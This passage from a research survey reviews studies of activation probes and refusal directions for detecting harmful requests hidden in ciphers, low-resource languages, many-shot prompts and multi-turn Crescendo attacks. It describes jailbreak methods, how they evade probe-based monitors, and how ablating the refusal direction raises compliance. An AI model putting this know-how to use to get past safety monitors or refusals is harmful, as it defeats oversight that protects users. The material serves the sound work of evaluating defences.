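The new probe scored 99.90% on plain text. The paper gives its result on ciphers as "over 98.85%" in the abstract and "up to 98.85%" in the introduction, but the new probe's cipher scores range from 97.07% to 98.94%. In the detailed results, 98.85% appears only as the score of an older probe, SWiM, on the cipher that swaps neighbouring letters.

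Like Zhang and colleagues' controls, the comparison before and after fine-tuning helps account for surface cues. Length and other such cues were available to the probe both times, so they can't easily explain a rise from about 62% to 98%. They might explain why the scores before fine-tuning were above chance, since length alone reached 65% in Zhang and colleagues' data.

However, once the model can read the text, the probe may be detecting the text's topic and not the user's intent. The paper doesn't name the test set for this experiment, but the plain-text score is very close to the 99.88% the probe reached in another experiment, on English conversations from a set that combines biological attacks with ordinary user chats. If He and colleagues used that set here, the probe could score high by recognizing the topic alone. They also report only AUROC for the ciphers, so the probe's recall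 at a low false positive rate is unknown.

### A conflicting result from a larger model

Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, found that probes trained only on plain text had limited success detecting harmful requests in cipher, even when the model had learned the cipher. They studied copies of Llama-3.1-70B after a two-stage attack that taught the model a cipher and then trained it to answer harmful requests in that cipher. Adding one family of ciphers to the probe's training data sharply improved detection. The final probe, trained on several ciphers, detected 96.8% to 99.5% of harmful requests in three ciphers absent from its training data.

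Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Youstra and colleagues used a probe that read only the last token at one layer, applied it to models that had learned to comply with harmful requests, and measured accuracy at a fixed threshold instead of AUROC.

The improvement from adding ciphers is hard to interpret because every enciphered test request was harmful. The researchers deliberately left harmless use of the attacked models out of the benchmark. A probe could therefore have achieved near-perfect results by treating all enciphered text as harmful. That might be acceptable to a company whose customers have no reason to use ciphers, but it wouldn't show that the probe had detected the harmful content.

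### When the cipher is explained only in the prompt

He and colleagues show that a plain-text probe can start working on a cipher once the model has learned to read it. In the guard study, the encodings that passed every check leave the text fairly easy to recover. The Caesar result shows that a high probe reading doesn't prove that the model understood anything. Neither study establishes that the signal appears only when the model understands the text, because a linear probe can miss content that is there.

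Both studies also leave out an important case, a cipher explained in the prompt. An attacker can use one without access to fine-tuning, and a capable model may work out the request from the explanation. Fine-tuning gives a model many examples, so it can learn to represent enciphered text much as it represents plain text. A model that first sees the cipher in the prompt may have to decode the request step by step, and the decoded meaning may emerge after the layer or token that the probe reads.

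In a partial test, Frank (2026, *How Alignment Routes*) taught three chat models a letter-substitution cipher through examples in the prompt, then measured activations along a direction fitted to plain text. The average score fell by 70% in Gemma-2-2B and 88% in Phi-4-mini for harmful requests, and by 66% in Qwen3-8B for politically sensitive questions. The models mostly tried to decode the text or solve it as a puzzle, and did not refuse.

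Frank also identified an attention head in each model that helps start a refusal. Replacing that head's activation in Phi with the one from the plain version of the request produced refusals in 58 of 120 cases, versus none with the cipher alone. This suggests Phi could still refuse but wasn't getting the signal that normally triggers a refusal. The same replacement had no effect in Qwen, but by the same automated measure Qwen refused only nine of the 120 plain prompts.

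In Phi, the enciphered requests scored about the same as harmless ones at the layer containing this head, but higher in later layers. A probe on those later layers might detect harmful requests that the refusal process misses. But Frank could not determine whether the later signal reflected the decoded meaning or just the processing of a cipher. The reported drops in average score also don't show how well a probe would separate harmful from harmless requests in the same cipher.

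Larger models may retain more of the signal. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) trained a small neural network on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, without training Llama on ciphers. The network classified prompts in 20 ciphers with 73% accuracy, compared with 86% for natural languages. Llama's activations for an English sentence were much less similar to those for its enciphered version than to those for its translation. However, the network's training data covered about half of the languages and ciphers combined, so these results don't show how well a probe trained only on plain text would work. Wu and Wei found that harmful intent in wrapped requests, some of them encoded, is easier to detect in larger models, but their finding has the same limitation.

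A full test would need a model that has been shown to decode a cipher explained in the prompt. It would take probes trained on plain text and apply them, without retraining, at several layers to harmful and harmless requests on the same topics, all written in that cipher. It should also probe activations during the reply, because a model that decodes the request only while answering could represent little of the harmful content by the end of the prompt.

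## Languages other than English

Translating a request changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning, as a cipher does. The difference is that chat models learn many languages in training, some from a lot of text and others from very little. A detector fitted to English prompts can work in another language only if the model represents a sentence and its translation similarly.

Researchers in these experiments ran fixed lists of English prompts through translation software and did not search for the wording that would best evade a detector, so the results measure robustness to distribution shift rather than to adversarial optimization. Failures on such prompts affect ordinary speakers of a language as well as attackers. An attacker can still try several languages and keep whichever evades the detector.

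### One refusal direction in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. (A different Wang led *False Sense of Security*.) The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The team gave three chat models 572 harmful prompts per language, translated the replies back into English and used an automated judge to identify refusals. The table shows how often the models did not refuse.

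| Model | English | German | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

These compliance rates may overstate the harm, because a confused or irrelevant reply can also count as a failure to refuse.

The researchers then removed the English refusal direction, found by difference in means, while the models answered in other languages. Compliance rose sharply in all of them, including from 57% to 87% in Yoruba on Gemma. Removing directions fitted to German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models normally refuse. Adding the English direction lowered compliance. On Gemma, compliance fell to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

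The directions transfer because they are nearly parallel. At the layer and token where Wang and colleagues extracted each one, its cosine similarity with the other languages' directions was consistently high. However, before extracting the directions, they kept only the harmful prompts that the model leaned towards refusing. The directions therefore reflect prompts on which the refusal process was already working rather than those that get through.

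### How directions can match while the groups overlap

Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors. It doesn't measure how far apart the harmful and harmless averages are or how widely individual prompts scatter around them, and a detector depends on both.

In the earlier two-number example, the English averages were (5, 4) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for benign ones, which gave the direction (4, 3). Suppose that in another language the averages are (3, 2.5) and (1, 1). The difference is (2, 1.5), which points in exactly the same direction, but the gap between the average scores has halved from 5 to 2.5. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, then

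AUROC = Φ(gap / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With invented spreads, three languages could compare like this:

| | Cosine similarity with English | Gap | Spread (s) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| Language A | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| Language B | 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.72 |

Removing the direction could stop refusals in all three languages, because it deletes the component along that direction whatever its size. This kind of experiment shows that later layers use the direction, but not that a boundary separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

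Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is the average distance to the other prompts in its group and b is the average distance to the prompts in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the two clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. On Llama, English scored 0.496, while German, Chinese and Thai scored between 0.218 and 0.241. English also scored highest on the other two models. Successful attacks tended to lie between the harmful and harmless clusters. The researchers conclude that weak separation is a key reason translated requests get through.

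Their own scores only partly fit that explanation. On Llama, Yoruba had a higher silhouette score than German (0.317 against 0.218), yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The researchers attribute Yoruba's score to a compact but poorly separated harmful cluster. The silhouette score is also a poor measure of how well harmful requests can be detected, because two groups can be cleanly separated by a boundary and still score near zero if differences in topic and style spread each group much further than the gap between them.

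### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that set for which models clearly have little training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik.

| Language | Silhouette | Normal compliance | English direction removed | English direction added |
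|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

English had a silhouette of 0.356 and a normal compliance rate of 4.9%. On this model, weaker separation goes with more compliance. Yoruba also fits this pattern, with a silhouette of 0.085 and a compliance rate of 61.5%.

Removing the English direction raised compliance by 75 percentage points in Belarusian but only 7 in Tajik. That seems to show that the direction hardly matters in Tajik. But the model was already complying with 92% of the Tajik requests, so compliance could not have risen by more than 8 points. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left:

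normalized effect = (c_post − c_base) / (1 − c_base)

Here c_base is the compliance rate before the intervention and c_post is the rate after it. Compliance in Belarusian rose from about 0.24 to 0.99, so the effect is 0.75/0.76, or 0.99. The effect is 0.81 for Bashkir and 0.89 for Tajik. The few refusals the model gave in Bashkir and Tajik before the intervention depended on the English direction almost as much as the Belarusian ones did.

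A high baseline can also make a useless direction look effective. Compliance in Tajik was 92.0% both before and after Ivanova removed the direction fitted to Tajik, so the normalized effect is zero.

The correction magnifies noise near the ceiling. The model refused only about 46 of the 572 Tajik prompts, so a change of six replies moves the normalized effect by 0.13. In Belarusian, where the model refused about 430, the same change moves the effect by 0.01.

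Ivanova concludes that directions from the languages with almost no refusals do not reliably control refusal in any language. This fits the Bashkir direction, which had an effect of 0.01 on English and 0.25 on Belarusian, but it is too strong for the Tajik direction. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, a normalized effect of 0.63, and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. Both directions may be poor partly because the method fits them to harmful prompts that the model leans towards refusing, and there are few such prompts in these languages.

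How closely a language's direction matches the English one also depends on the layer. At layer 30, where the English direction works best, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. A detector that reads the best layer for English could therefore miss a signal that is clearer at another layer. The study covers only one model, and Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages studied, checked the translations through Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

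### The case that only the threshold is wrong

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured how well an English direction detects harmful requests in other languages, which none of the experiments above did. They tested 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Ten were high-resource, with more than 1% each, and six were low-resource, with less than 0.1% each: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

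The average refusal rate for harmful requests across a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some degree.

Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in the other languages along it. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including some in which the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower than they had in the high-resource languages. As with the role-play wrapper in the earlier example, the direction still tends to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the old threshold is too high.

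If so, a defender needs only a new threshold, which takes far less data to fit than a new direction. One or two labelled examples of each class in the target language often improved the classifier noticeably. A direction fitted from scratch to the same examples usually did worse.

The researchers also built a classifier from ten directions instead of one and used it to steer the models. The system added the harmfulness direction to the activations when the classifier flagged a prompt and removed the direction otherwise. With 32 examples of each class from the target language, the refusal rate for harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. For Llama, steering with those examples widened the gap between harmful and harmless refusal rates from 26.6 to 41.5 points, but steering with a classifier trained only on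 high-resource languages narrowed it to 19.0.

Gemma and Qwen still answered many harmful requests, but for different reasons. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma answered. It had correctly flagged 68% of those that Qwen answered, but Qwen answered them even after the system added the direction. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, and Qwen still answered most of the flagged ones.

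A detector that blocks requests itself would avoid this second problem, since it doesn't rely on the model to refuse. Judged as such a detector, the classifier caught about 85% of the harmful requests on Qwen, 91% on Gemma and 68% on Llama. The evidence is weakest on false alarms, because every harmless prompt came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The team also tried two other sets of harmful prompts, written or checked by native speakers, but paired these with Alpaca prompts too.

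The paper's title is stronger than its text, where Aziz and colleagues say only that a complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many of the failures. In those cases, the signal could be present but weak.

### Harder harmless prompts

Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that using Alpaca for the harmless prompts made transfer across languages look better than it was. They trained a logistic probe on English activations at the last token and applied it to nine other languages, once with easy harmless prompts and once with hard ones. In the easy condition, the probe had to separate AdvBench from Alpaca, a task on which prompt length alone gives an AUROC of 0.688.

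The hard condition used XSTest. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made its unsafe prompts by lightly editing the safe ones. Length alone gives an AUROC of only 0.534 on this set.

In the easy condition, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of at least 0.977 in every language. With XSTest, AUROC fell by 0.003 in English and by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in mid-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. On a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, the drops were 0.002, 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251. The table gives some of the Qwen results. Its last column measures translation quality, where 100 is perfect.

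| Language | Easy AUROC | Hard AUROC | Drop | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 67.6 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 72.0 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.208 | 68.6 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.204 | 61.9 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.416 | 55.5 |

Changing the threshold doesn't improve how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. If the scores for each group followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.79 would catch only about 31% of harmful prompts at a 5% false positive rate. In Amharic, the confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have been no better than guessing.

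Besides the harmless prompts, the comparison also changes the harmful ones, from AdvBench's blunt instructions to XSTest's short questions. The probe also reads layer 13 of Qwen in one condition and layer 23 in the other. The drop therefore measures how much harder the whole task is. Balani and Panda also describe XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as safe, when they are unsafe. This error wouldn't change the AUROCs as long as the labels were consistent.

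A bigger concern is that the probe was trained on the English originals of all the prompts it was later tested on in translation. With only 450 training examples and 3,584 numbers per activation, it could have fitted each prompt's label individually. Translations with activations close to those of the originals would then get the right label even if the probe had learned nothing general about harm. Zhang and colleagues' probe on guard models had the same problem, and it scored lower on requests that were not in its training data. Some of the decline in Telugu or Swahili may therefore show only that the activations for those translations are further from those for the English originals.

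### Is it the model or the translation?

Poor translation could produce the same pattern, since translation software is also weakest in languages with little data. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely their short character sequences matched the original (chrF). Lower chrF scores correlated with larger drops across the nine languages, but the correlation was no longer significant without Amharic. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal chrF scores, yet the drop in Telugu was five times that in Arabic and eleven times that in Vietnamese. Resource level still correlated with the drop at 0.70 after they adjusted for chrF.

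These controls make it unlikely that general translation quality explains everything, but chrF can miss the errors that matter most for XSTest. Two of the ten types of safe prompt depend on English words with double meanings or on figures of speech. A program might translate "execute a plan" with a verb that means putting someone to death. That verb becomes "execute" again when translated back, so the prompt gets a perfect chrF score even though its translation sounds violent.

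Those two types make up 50 of the 250 safe prompts. If translation made all 50 indistinguishable from unsafe ones, an otherwise perfect AUROC would fall to 0.90. Such errors could explain at most about half of the drop in Telugu, and much less of the drop in Amharic.

Another possible cause is how models split text into tokens. Qwen uses about one token per English word for the Mandarin prompts but more than eight for the Telugu ones, which could spread the meaning over too many tokens. Once Balani and Panda adjusted for both token count and chrF, resource level no longer had a significant effect. Token count didn't have one either, and nine languages are too few to separate the two. Hindi fits the token explanation poorly, because on Qwen it needs about as many tokens per word as Amharic, but its AUROC dropped by only 0.069.

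### Fitting a new probe in each language

When an English probe fails in Telugu or Swahili, the model may still represent harm in that language, but along a different direction. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) fitted new probes in each of 18 languages, using 385 harmful AdvBench prompts, each paired with a harmless version of the same structure and length.

Under plain translation, the new probes had AUROCs of at least 0.85 in every language except those with the fewest resources. The exceptions included Yoruba and Zulu, where the probes were close to chance in the late layers of all three models tested. The probes exceeded 0.85 in Swahili, although Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful requests in that language.

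Balani and Panda's English probe also did badly on Swahili, among other languages. The prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but both results make sense if the model represents some harmful content in Swahili in a form that the English direction captures poorly. A defender would then need to fit a new direction rather than just reset the threshold.

The probes behind Ifebi and colleagues' 0.85 figure may recognize vocabulary as much as intent. Each harmless version replaces the harmful phrase with an innocent one, so a probe trained within a language can learn which words tend to appear in the harmful and harmless versions, as Schwarz's word-based classifiers did in English. This makes the results for Yoruba and Zulu more striking, because they suggest that in late layers the final token holds little information even about the wording.

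The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In most languages, a probe can detect harmful requests. In the languages with the least training data, a direction derived from English separates harmful requests from everyday ones much better than it separates them from harmless requests that use alarming words. For Yoruba, Zulu and perhaps Amharic, there may be little signal for a last-token probe to detect when the harmless prompts closely match the harmful ones.

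### Literal and culturally adapted requests

All of these prompts were first written in English, and people don't usually phrase requests like machine translations. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers prepare two versions of each harmful prompt in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, one a corrected literal translation and the other using wording and references natural to local speakers.

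For each language, they subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on harmful ones, at layer 16 of a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. They then calculated what share of the English direction the resulting direction retained, using the measure Chowdhury and colleagues applied to role play. The share was below 10% for 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and negative for several. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for adapted ones.

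Culturally adapting the prompts made little consistent difference. In Hausa, the adapted prompts scored lower along the English direction than the literal ones on all three models. In Amharic on Qwen, they scored higher, with a retained share of 0.5% compared with −1.2%. Some adaptations were slight. In one Swahili pair about a fake bank account, the only change was a different word for "fake".

Within each language, the literal and adapted directions had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. But both directions subtract the same safe average, and the safe prompts came from unrelated datasets, such as a collection of parallel English and Twi text, so the similarity could come from differences between the datasets. For example, if those differences contribute 10 units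 to both directions and each version adds one unit along its own axis, the directions are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, even though the only part they share has nothing to do with harm.

The same issue may explain much of the conflict with Aziz and colleagues, who found good transfer in Swahili and Amharic. Neither study isolated harmfulness from other differences between its harmful and harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues translated one harmful set and one harmless set into every language, so any difference between the two sets was present in all of them and would have made the direction appear to transfer. Oppong and colleagues used different safe prompts in each language, which would make transfer appear to fail.

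The native speakers also read the models' replies, and many of the replies were clearly confused. Qwen answered a Twi prompt in French and said the question seemed to be in Wolof, and its Amharic replies often contained corrupted script. The team's main example of a model that understood a harmful request and complied anyway is a Mistral reply in Swahili about selling stolen goods. In one place they say the reply shows clear comprehension, but the note beside it says the model had only a limited understanding of the prompt.

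## Many-shot prompts and long conversations

A many-shot prompt, an attack that Anil and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves a harmful request unchanged but puts many examples of an assistant complying in front of it. Unlike an optimized suffix, the examples come before the request, so they can change the activation of every word in it. A detector fitted to single requests may then miss a harmful request that it would catch without the examples.

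### Why examples can move an unchanged request

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each example as evidence about which persona the model should adopt. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the model's starting tendency, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, p is 5% after one example, 12% after four, 50% after 16 and 98% after 64. The right-hand side grows gradually, but the behaviour seems to change suddenly.

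Bigelow and colleagues fitted this formula, with an extra term for steering, to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to yes/no questions about personas such as narcissism, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. On held-out data, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's probabilities was 0.98. The test did not include harmful requests, and the formula predicts the model's answers rather than a detector's readings.

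### The drift from harmful to benign

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, examined activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. They fitted two directions to the activations from a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts with no examples before them. They then projected the final-token activation of a harmful request onto these fixed directions after placing 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the request.

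After one example, the activations clustered in the harmful region. The clusters moved progressively closer to the benign region after two, four and eight examples, and after 16 the cluster lay entirely on the benign side. Both models showed the same pattern.

It is less clear what the movement in the activations represents. PCA ignores the labels "harmful" and "benign", so its main directions can also reflect differences in topic or style between the two sets. Activations at the final token tend to reflect whether the model will refuse, so the drift could be only a loss of the refusal signal, as *HARC* found with persona role play.

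Chen and colleagues explain the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. Earlier theoretical work showed that the effect of context on a transformer layer can be rewritten as a series of small changes to the layer's weights. They treat these changes as the steps that training on the harmful examples would take. For small steps, the shift in the request's activation Z is then approximately

shift ≈ −(η/N) × Σ (∇Z · ∇Lᵢ)

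Lᵢ is the training loss on example i, ∇Lᵢ and ∇Z are the gradients of that loss and of the request's activation with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. The examples should therefore push the activation in the same direction as real training on them would.

This account suggests a mechanism but doesn't establish it. The derivation assumes that context acts like a training step, and the experiments don't compare the drift with that of a model actually fine-tuned on the same examples. Also, because the formula divides by N, 16 examples produce about the same shift as one if every example pushes in a similar direction, unless η grows with N. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why the drift continues.

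### What one safety example restores

If harmful examples in a prompt act like harmful training, a refusal might act like safety training. Chen and colleagues tested this by taking prompts with 32 harmful examples and adding one fixed exchange in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The table shows the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, as classified by Llama Guard 3.

| Position of the safety example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
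|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Putting the safety example last also kept the attack success rate at or below about 4% on both open models with up to 256 harmful examples. It hardly affected ordinary use. Llama's score on school math problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 9.0% to 9.2%.

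The undefended figures are less consistent. The main results list a 39.5% attack success rate for Qwen on HarmBench with 32 examples, but the description of the longer tests lists 22.0% with 32 examples and 39.5% only with 256. The defence looks effective on either figure, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues describe the safety example as pulling the request's activation back into the harmful region, but they measured only attack success. An example placed after the request can't change the request's activations, so it must restore safe behaviour through later tokens, such as those where the reply begins. A probe that reads the request would give the same score with or without it. The example helped least when placed before the request, where it could have changed those activations.

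### From a drifting cluster to a detection rate

A projection plot can't show how many attacks a detector would catch at a fixed false positive rate, because that requires a threshold, the scores of individual attacks, and harmless prompts of the same kind. Chen and colleagues plotted harmful requests after harmful examples, but not harmless requests after the same examples. They report no detection rates, and they measured activations with at most 16 examples.

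The plot also leaves out most of the activation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first two components in a similar plot for Llama-3-8B accounted for only 6.7% of the variance. Harmful requests could overlap with benign ones in the plot and still be easy to separate along another direction.

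Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore also trained a probe on full activations, which gives the closest available measure to a detection rate. They studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and moves towards a harmful answer over several turns. They took five conversations in which the attack succeeded, kept the final reply fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received. Their probe, a small neural network trained on single exchanges, was at least 99.7% accurate on new single exchanges. As they restored more of the conversation, the probe labelled fewer tokens of the same reply harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn.

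The result held for ordinary Llama-3-8B and for a version trained to disrupt its own harmful activations. It also hardly changed when the researchers supplied the whole history as a single user message, so it didn't depend on having separate turns. But the probe was nonlinear, there were only five conversations, and the researchers measured the share of tokens labelled harmful in successful attacks, which doesn't show how many attacks the probe would catch. They also didn't measure false alarms on long harmless conversations.

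Those false alarms should be measured separately. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag about 1% of a general collection of instructions, and the same threshold flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. A threshold set on short prompts could be just as inaccurate for long ones. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that padding the context with harmless text shifted agents' refusal rates unpredictably. Some probes also miss short harmful passages in long inputs. A fair test of many-shot prompts would therefore include harmless prompts of the same length.

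However, a detector might not need the final request, because later text can't change the activations of the first harmful example. Chen and colleagues checked that Llama Guard 3 classed every question and answer in their examples as unsafe, so a detector that scored each exchange separately could have flagged these prompts long before the final request. Crescendo is harder to catch this way because its early turns look harmless on their own.

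### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Drift is a problem for a detector even if the direction it uses keeps its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that the meaning can change too. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and yes/no questions with known answers. They presented each question once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and read the activation at the answer. A logistic probe trained on general questions gave each answer a factuality score, and the researchers computed

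margin = sum over questions of (score of true answer − score of false answer)

A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the direction has reversed.

In a first test, a user told the model it was "opposite day" and asked it to give the opposite of each real answer. After a few turns, the margin became negative, and a similar direction for ethics also reversed. The probe might only have learned which answer the model was expected to give. To rule that out, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day prompts included, so that it had to identify true answers with or without the instruction.

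They then inserted two existing conversations before the questions. One was about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model made claims about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for general science questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. The model's answers to the chakra questions also changed, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%.

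The reversal seems to depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two models about consciousness, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the largest Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change.

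Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering, using a separate direction read just before the answer. Adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" both without a conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakra conversation. Steering that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another.

These experiments show that a linear direction can work well on short prompts, and keep working on general questions during a conversation, but fail on questions about the conversation's topic. Checking a harmfulness detector with unrelated requests after a many-shot prompt could therefore give false reassurance. But Lampinen and colleagues didn't test harmfulness. Their probes scored answers, not requests, and the ethics direction reversed under an explicit instruction to give opposite answers. It is still unknown whether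 a harmfulness direction would reverse after harmful examples.

### Position on a refusal-related axis

Even an ordinary system prompt can change how well a fixed attack works. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) compared models in different "operational states": with no added system prompt, or with a prompt telling them to adopt one of five personality types. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. Without an attack, the models complied with none of the harmful requests in any state.

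To see whether activations tracked these differences, they ran 50 attacked requests in each of six states on Llama-2-13B. A logistic probe trained on activations at the final input token distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of up to 0.976. Each state's average position along the probe's direction had a correlation of 0.94 with its attack success rate.

That correlation is less informative than it looks. Suppose successful attacks average a score of s₁ and failed ones s₀, whatever the state. If a share q of attacks succeeds in a state, its average score is

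mean = q·s₁ + (1 − q)·s₀

This is linear in q, so any probe that separates successes from failures equally well in every state would produce a correlation near 1. The correlation therefore adds little information beyond the AUROC.

Applying the direction to new states is a better test. Park and colleagues did this with 15 role prompts shared by real users, such as a philosophy tutor and a performance engineer. The AUROC was 0.890, and the correlation between average position and attack success was 0.61, so the direction keeps much of its predictive value when the context changes. Every request was harmful, so the probe learned only which attacks worked, and the name "refusal-related" doesn't mean that the direction detects harm. Park and colleagues used system prompts rather than conversations, and didn't test whether moving an activation along the direction changes the outcome.

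### Does the request move, or does the direction change meaning?

The drift and the operational-state results suggest that the context moves a request along a direction whose meaning stays fixed. The conversation results suggest that the direction itself can come to mean something else. Chen and colleagues' plot is compatible with both. In the earlier two-number example, the average harmful prompt scored 6.4 and the average benign one 1.4. Suppose that many-shot examples lower the harmful score to 1.4. The consequences depend on what happens to harmless requests after the same examples:

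| | Harmful | Harmless | Consequence for a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.4 | 1.4 | works |
| All requests shift together | 1.4 | −3.6 | needs a new threshold |
| Only harmful requests move | 1.4 | 1.4 | needs another direction or position |
| The direction reverses | 1.4 | 6.4 | flags the harmless requests |

A plot of harmful requests alone would look the same in the last three rows.

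Other experiments give some support to the idea that a direction keeps its meaning as examples accumulate. In Bigelow and colleagues' personality tests, steering added a nearly constant amount to the log-odds regardless of the number of examples. If the direction's meaning had reversed, the effect of steering should have reversed too. With many examples, though, the answers were already near their ceiling, which left little room to detect a change.

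*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a direction in activation space that runs from role-playing to a model's default assistant persona. During conversations about therapy or philosophy, models drifted towards the role-playing end, but they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code. In a separate test, models received a role-play prompt in the first turn and a harmful question in the second. They gave harmful answers more often when their first reply was further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Steering towards the assistant end also reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign a persona. The direction therefore seems to keep a similar meaning across contexts, although it represents a persona rather than harm.

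The latest user message predicted a model's position on that axis well, but not how far the position had moved since the model's previous reply. Earlier turns can still matter for safety. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that the share of safe replies fell to about 45% by the eleventh turn. Much later in the conversations, replies stayed less safe even when more of the simulated user's messages looked safe. Some of those messages may still have pursued a harmful aim indirectly, so this doesn't prove that the earlier turns were responsible.

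To help separate the explanations, researchers could put matched harmful and harmless requests after the same examples and compare their scores along the original direction. This would show which row of the table applies. They could also fit a new direction to those prompts to see whether the model still represents the difference in another form or the linear signal has weakened at that layer and token.

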